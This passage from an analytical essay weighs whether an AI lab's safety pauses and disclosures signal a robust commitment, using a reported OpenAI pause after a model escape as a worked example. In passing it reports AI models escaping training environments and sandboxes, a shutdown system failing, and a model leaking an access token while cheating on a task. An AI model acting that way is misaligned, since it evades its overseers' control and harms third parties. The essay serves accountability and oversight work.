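| The lab is ahead | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Pausing is strong evidence of a robust commitment if the lab is behind its competitors, but only weak evidence if it is ahead. Refusing to pause is good reason to doubt the commitment when the lab has a comfortable lead. It is weaker evidence when the lab is behind, because many labs with robust commitments would also refuse in that position.

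A lab can make a pause look like a bigger sacrifice than it is by pausing shortly after a product launch, when it has less to lose, or by proposing that all labs pause together. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting. A joint pause might be excellent policy, but a leading lab gives up little by proposing one, since it would keep its lead. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check how much ground OpenAI lost.

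### What the lab lets others see

An opportunistic lab would normally leave out facts that hurt it, so an admission can be good evidence of a robust commitment, especially if outsiders wouldn't have found out anyway. In September OpenAI admitted that its automatic shutdown had failed, which outsiders probably couldn't have discovered. It also disclosed that an internal model had published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. This disclosure is weaker evidence because anyone might have come across the token.

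A lab can imitate candor by admitting small faults, and some damaging disclosures also advertise its models. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that when Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, it still published a 244-page safety report on the model. Readers learned that the model was dangerous, but also that it was exceptionally good at hacking, which would have appealed to companies that wanted help with their own security.

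A commitment to pause also looks more robust if the pause ends when there is evidence that the problem is fixed, rather than on a set date. A lab that announces a two-week pause knows in advance how much it is giving up. If it promises to wait until it has fixed the problem, it may have to wait for months, and an opportunistic lab would be less willing to take that chance. However, an opportunistic lab could set a condition so loose that it can declare it met whenever it likes. OpenAI promised in September to stay paused until it had validated its fix and done more adversarial testing, according to IANS. This is better than a date, but the published condition did not include how much testing OpenAI would do or what result would have kept the pause going.

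OpenAI later gave some evidence that the testing had been serious. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI's own models, instructed to attack the environment, escaped hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in widely used software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company would struggle to invent such a flaw, since the software's maintainers can check.

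Direct access for outsiders is better still, because a lab that lies to people with access risks exposure. But a lab can weaken this check by picking friendly reviewers or showing them only the parts that are ready. One sign of real access is that reviewers sometimes find problems. On 22 October METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, KSL reported. This suggests that they had real access, and that the defences still had weaknesses three weeks after training restarted.

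Checking that a pause happened at all is harder, because nobody outside a data centre can see whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The chip accounting in the CSET table would help, and a lab could offer it voluntarily by letting an auditor read its usage logs for the weeks of a pause.

### Who can overrule the lab

All these signs concern what the lab is like now, and the lab may change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, and identifies two difficulties that also apply to labs. First, an actor's good behaviour today may be a poor guide to how it will behave once it has far more power. Second, its leaders or their aims may change, so a signal that was honest when sent may no longer mean anything.

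Patell and Guest consider two remedies. An actor can arrange to lose something if it breaks its promise, but the loss has to be larger than anything it could gain by doing so, which may be a great deal. Or it can give what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible.

A law, contract or independent body can make a promise expensive to break or prevent the lab from breaking it. California's fine of up to $1 million per violation is small for a lab that would save $300 million by skipping a delay. An outside trustee who must approve every release would come closer to preventing a breach, provided that the lab could not replace the trustee.

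Accepting such a limit is a strong sign of a robust commitment because an opportunistic lab would have to give up the freedom it values. Once in place, the limit makes both robust and opportunistic labs more reliable, so the promises a lab keeps afterwards reveal less about its character. That should be an acceptable trade for someone who only needs to know whether the lab will keep its promise.

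The most common imitation of outside oversight is a committee that looks independent. In the 2025 policies compared in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google's response plans went to its own internal councils, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reported to the company's leaders and a committee of its board. Anthropic sent high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such committees may do good work, but most of their members answer to the company. A lab can also point to a law that covers only its easier promises. OpenAI (2026) explained, when introducing its framework for the Californian and European rules, that its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. Outsiders should check whether the law covers a promise before assuming that a regulator could enforce it.

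### OpenAI's September pause as a worked example

OpenAI's September pause followed a research model's escape from its offline training environment on 20 September 2026. The next table shows how likely each notable feature of the episode would be for a lab with a robust commitment to stopping dangerous work and for a lab with an opportunistic one. The probabilities are illustrative, and other people would choose different ones.

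| Feature | If robust | If opportunistic | Ratio by itself | Ratio allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused all frontier work after one run escaped | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Abandoned the escaped run for good | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Admitted that the automatic shutdown had failed | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Made restarting depend on a fix and more tests | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
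| Gave outside evaluators enough access to find new weaknesses | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Had no published rule that clearly required the wider pause | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stopped the escaped run about two hours late | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Announced the pause hours after other damaging news | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Took three weeks to disclose that training had resumed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
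| **All nine multiplied together** | | | **3.3** | **1.6** |

The lateness in the seventh row assumes that the alert was of the highest priority, so that the 30-minute rule applied.

Several circumstances made the pause easier for OpenAI. Its chips were in short supply, employees were resigning, the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and it had launched its best model 17 days earlier. An opportunistic lab might have paused for these reasons too, so they belong in the first row rather than in rows of their own. They raise the probability in that row to 0.30, from perhaps 0.15 in a quiet month.

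Multiplying the ratios in the fourth column gives 3.3, which would raise a prior of 25% to 53%. An admirer of OpenAI who counted only the five favourable rows would reach 78%, and a critic who counted only the four unfavourable ones would reach 9%.

But the 53% counts some evidence twice. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, within each kind of lab, knowing one feature doesn't help predict the next. Here it often does, because a company that publishes a frank report on a failure will nearly always include what it must fix before restarting. Among labs that had made the admission in the third row, perhaps 90% of robust ones and 75% of opportunistic ones would also set such a condition. The ratio for the condition is then 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, down from 1.6.

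Abandoning the escaped run adds little for a similar reason. A lab that has already stopped everything gives up little more by dropping a model that has learned to get around its controls, especially if it plans a fresh run, as OpenAI did. The unfavourable rows also overlap. The first row already includes the pressure on OpenAI, and the timing of the announcement and the three-week silence both concern how slowly OpenAI told the public, so the ratio for the announcement rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

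With these corrections, the total is 1.6 and the posterior is 35%. The favourable signs lose more weight than the unfavourable ones because more of them came from a single decision to write an open report.

Even 35% depends heavily on one guess, the probability that an opportunistic lab would have paused under the same pressure. If the pressure was great enough to make that probability 0.5, the first ratio falls to 1.2, the total is almost exactly 1 and the posterior stays at 25%. If the pressure made no difference and the probability is 0.15, the posterior is 52%. So the most useful thing an outsider could learn about this pause is how OpenAI's leaders talked about it before they announced it.

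An outsider who has already counted the August pause should discount the September pause further, because the same executives made both decisions within weeks of each other. One rough method is to count the September pause as half a case by taking the square root of its ratio, which gives 1.3 and raises the estimate from 25% to 30%.

The purpose of the pause is also in doubt. Yoder finds a similar difficulty in relations between states. A state may cooperate because of an issue that matters little to the country it is trying to reassure, and that country can't tell. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers, since the victims can complain to the police, the press and the courts. The pause is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger with no immediate victims, such as a model that might help someone make a weapon in a year's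 time.

### If the lab does the right thing, who cares why?

If OpenAI stopped a dangerous training run, the public would be safer in the short term whether its leaders were worried about humanity or about a Senate hearing. Many people will therefore consider the leaders' motives irrelevant.

For that week, the objection is right, and the scorer should give the same code to a promise kept for any reason. Motives matter for predicting the next case. Suppose that both kinds of lab act with probability 0.9 when they are under pressure, but that without pressure a robust lab still acts with probability 0.9 and an opportunistic one with probability 0.2. If there is a 40% chance that the pressure will have gone by the next trigger, the opportunistic lab's reliability is:

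0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The robust lab's is still 0.9. An outsider who knew that the pressure would last could stop worrying about the difference.

Readers can make this estimate without knowing what a lab intends. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns against equating what a signal means with what its sender intended. A signal that a company is behaving well is informative if it reliably accompanies good behaviour, even if the company did not intend to send it. On this view, "robust" describes how a lab acts across many circumstances. A lab that keeps its promises because a strict regulator is watching counts as robust as long as the regulator stays.

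### Signs that labs know about

Publishing a list of signs may make it less reliable, because labs will learn what outsiders look for and supply it. Rosenstock calls this gamification: once a signal brings rewards, people have a reason to produce it without the behaviour it used to indicate. For example, suppose 80% of robust labs and 20% of opportunistic ones now state conditions for ending a pause. The ratio between them is 4. If the opportunistic share rises to 60%, the ratio drops to 1.3.

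This is a serious problem for signs that are easy to produce, such as well-written blog posts, which outsiders should expect to become less informative. It is less serious for signs that meet Spence's condition. The unproductive workers in his model know that employers look at qualifications, but they don't get qualified because the extra pay isn't worth the effort. Similarly, an opportunistic Calder may know that inviting auditors would impress everyone and still not do it, because it would lose $180 million to gain $100 million.

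A larger reward can ruin such a sign. If Calder prepares to sell shares to the public and investors' trust raises the benefit to $200 million, the opportunistic version will invite the auditors too. Outsiders should therefore demand more of a lab when it has more to gain from looking careful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in the second half of 2026, so an inexpensive show of caution was weaker evidence than it would have been two years earlier.

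Rosenstock points out, though, that signals that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. If a lab had to be willing to fall a year behind to prove itself, robust labs might decline too, and the sign would no longer separate them from opportunistic ones.

Imitation can also benefit the public when the sign is hard to copy. A lab that lets auditors in or gives an outsider a veto, even if only to imitate a robust lab, has to accept the same restrictions, and the public gets some of the same protection. Copying an easy sign changes only the lab's public statements.

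### How a lab could make its next pause easier to judge

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, while its pause was still on, and its guidelines would make another pause more informative. Under them, someone outside the team that wrote a run's safety case must write a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. The senior leaders who review it, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident. The journalist Bu Shuqing gives a detailed summary in Chinese in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

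These rules are much better than the ones OpenAI had on 20 September, and outsiders can hold the company to them next time. But when OpenAI published them, it was still putting them into practice and expected to keep changing them. Everyone with a veto works for the company, and the summary gives no deadline for publishing the findings.

A lab that wanted outsiders to learn more from its next pause could add a few things at little expense:

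- Before training starts, publish the test results that would keep a pause going.
- On the day it decides to pause, lodge a dated record of the reasons with an outside body, which would publish it after a fixed period.
- Announce the restart on the day it happens.
- Let an auditor confirm from the chip logs what stopped and for how long.
- Test the shutdown system in front of outsiders. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company reports that it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and an observer with a stopwatch could confirm that.

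The second suggestion would have helped most with the September pause, because the lodged record could have shown whether OpenAI's leaders were responding to the danger or to press coverage. Changing two other features would also have made a large difference. If OpenAI had published its rule on safety cases in August and announced the restart on 1 October, the probabilities in the table would have given a ratio of 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 for the rule instead of 0.8, and 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 for the restart instead of 0.6. The announcement of the pause would no longer overlap with a later silence, so its ratio would return to 0.8. The total would have been about 6.8, enough to raise a prior of 25% to about 70%, with no change to the pause's length or cost.
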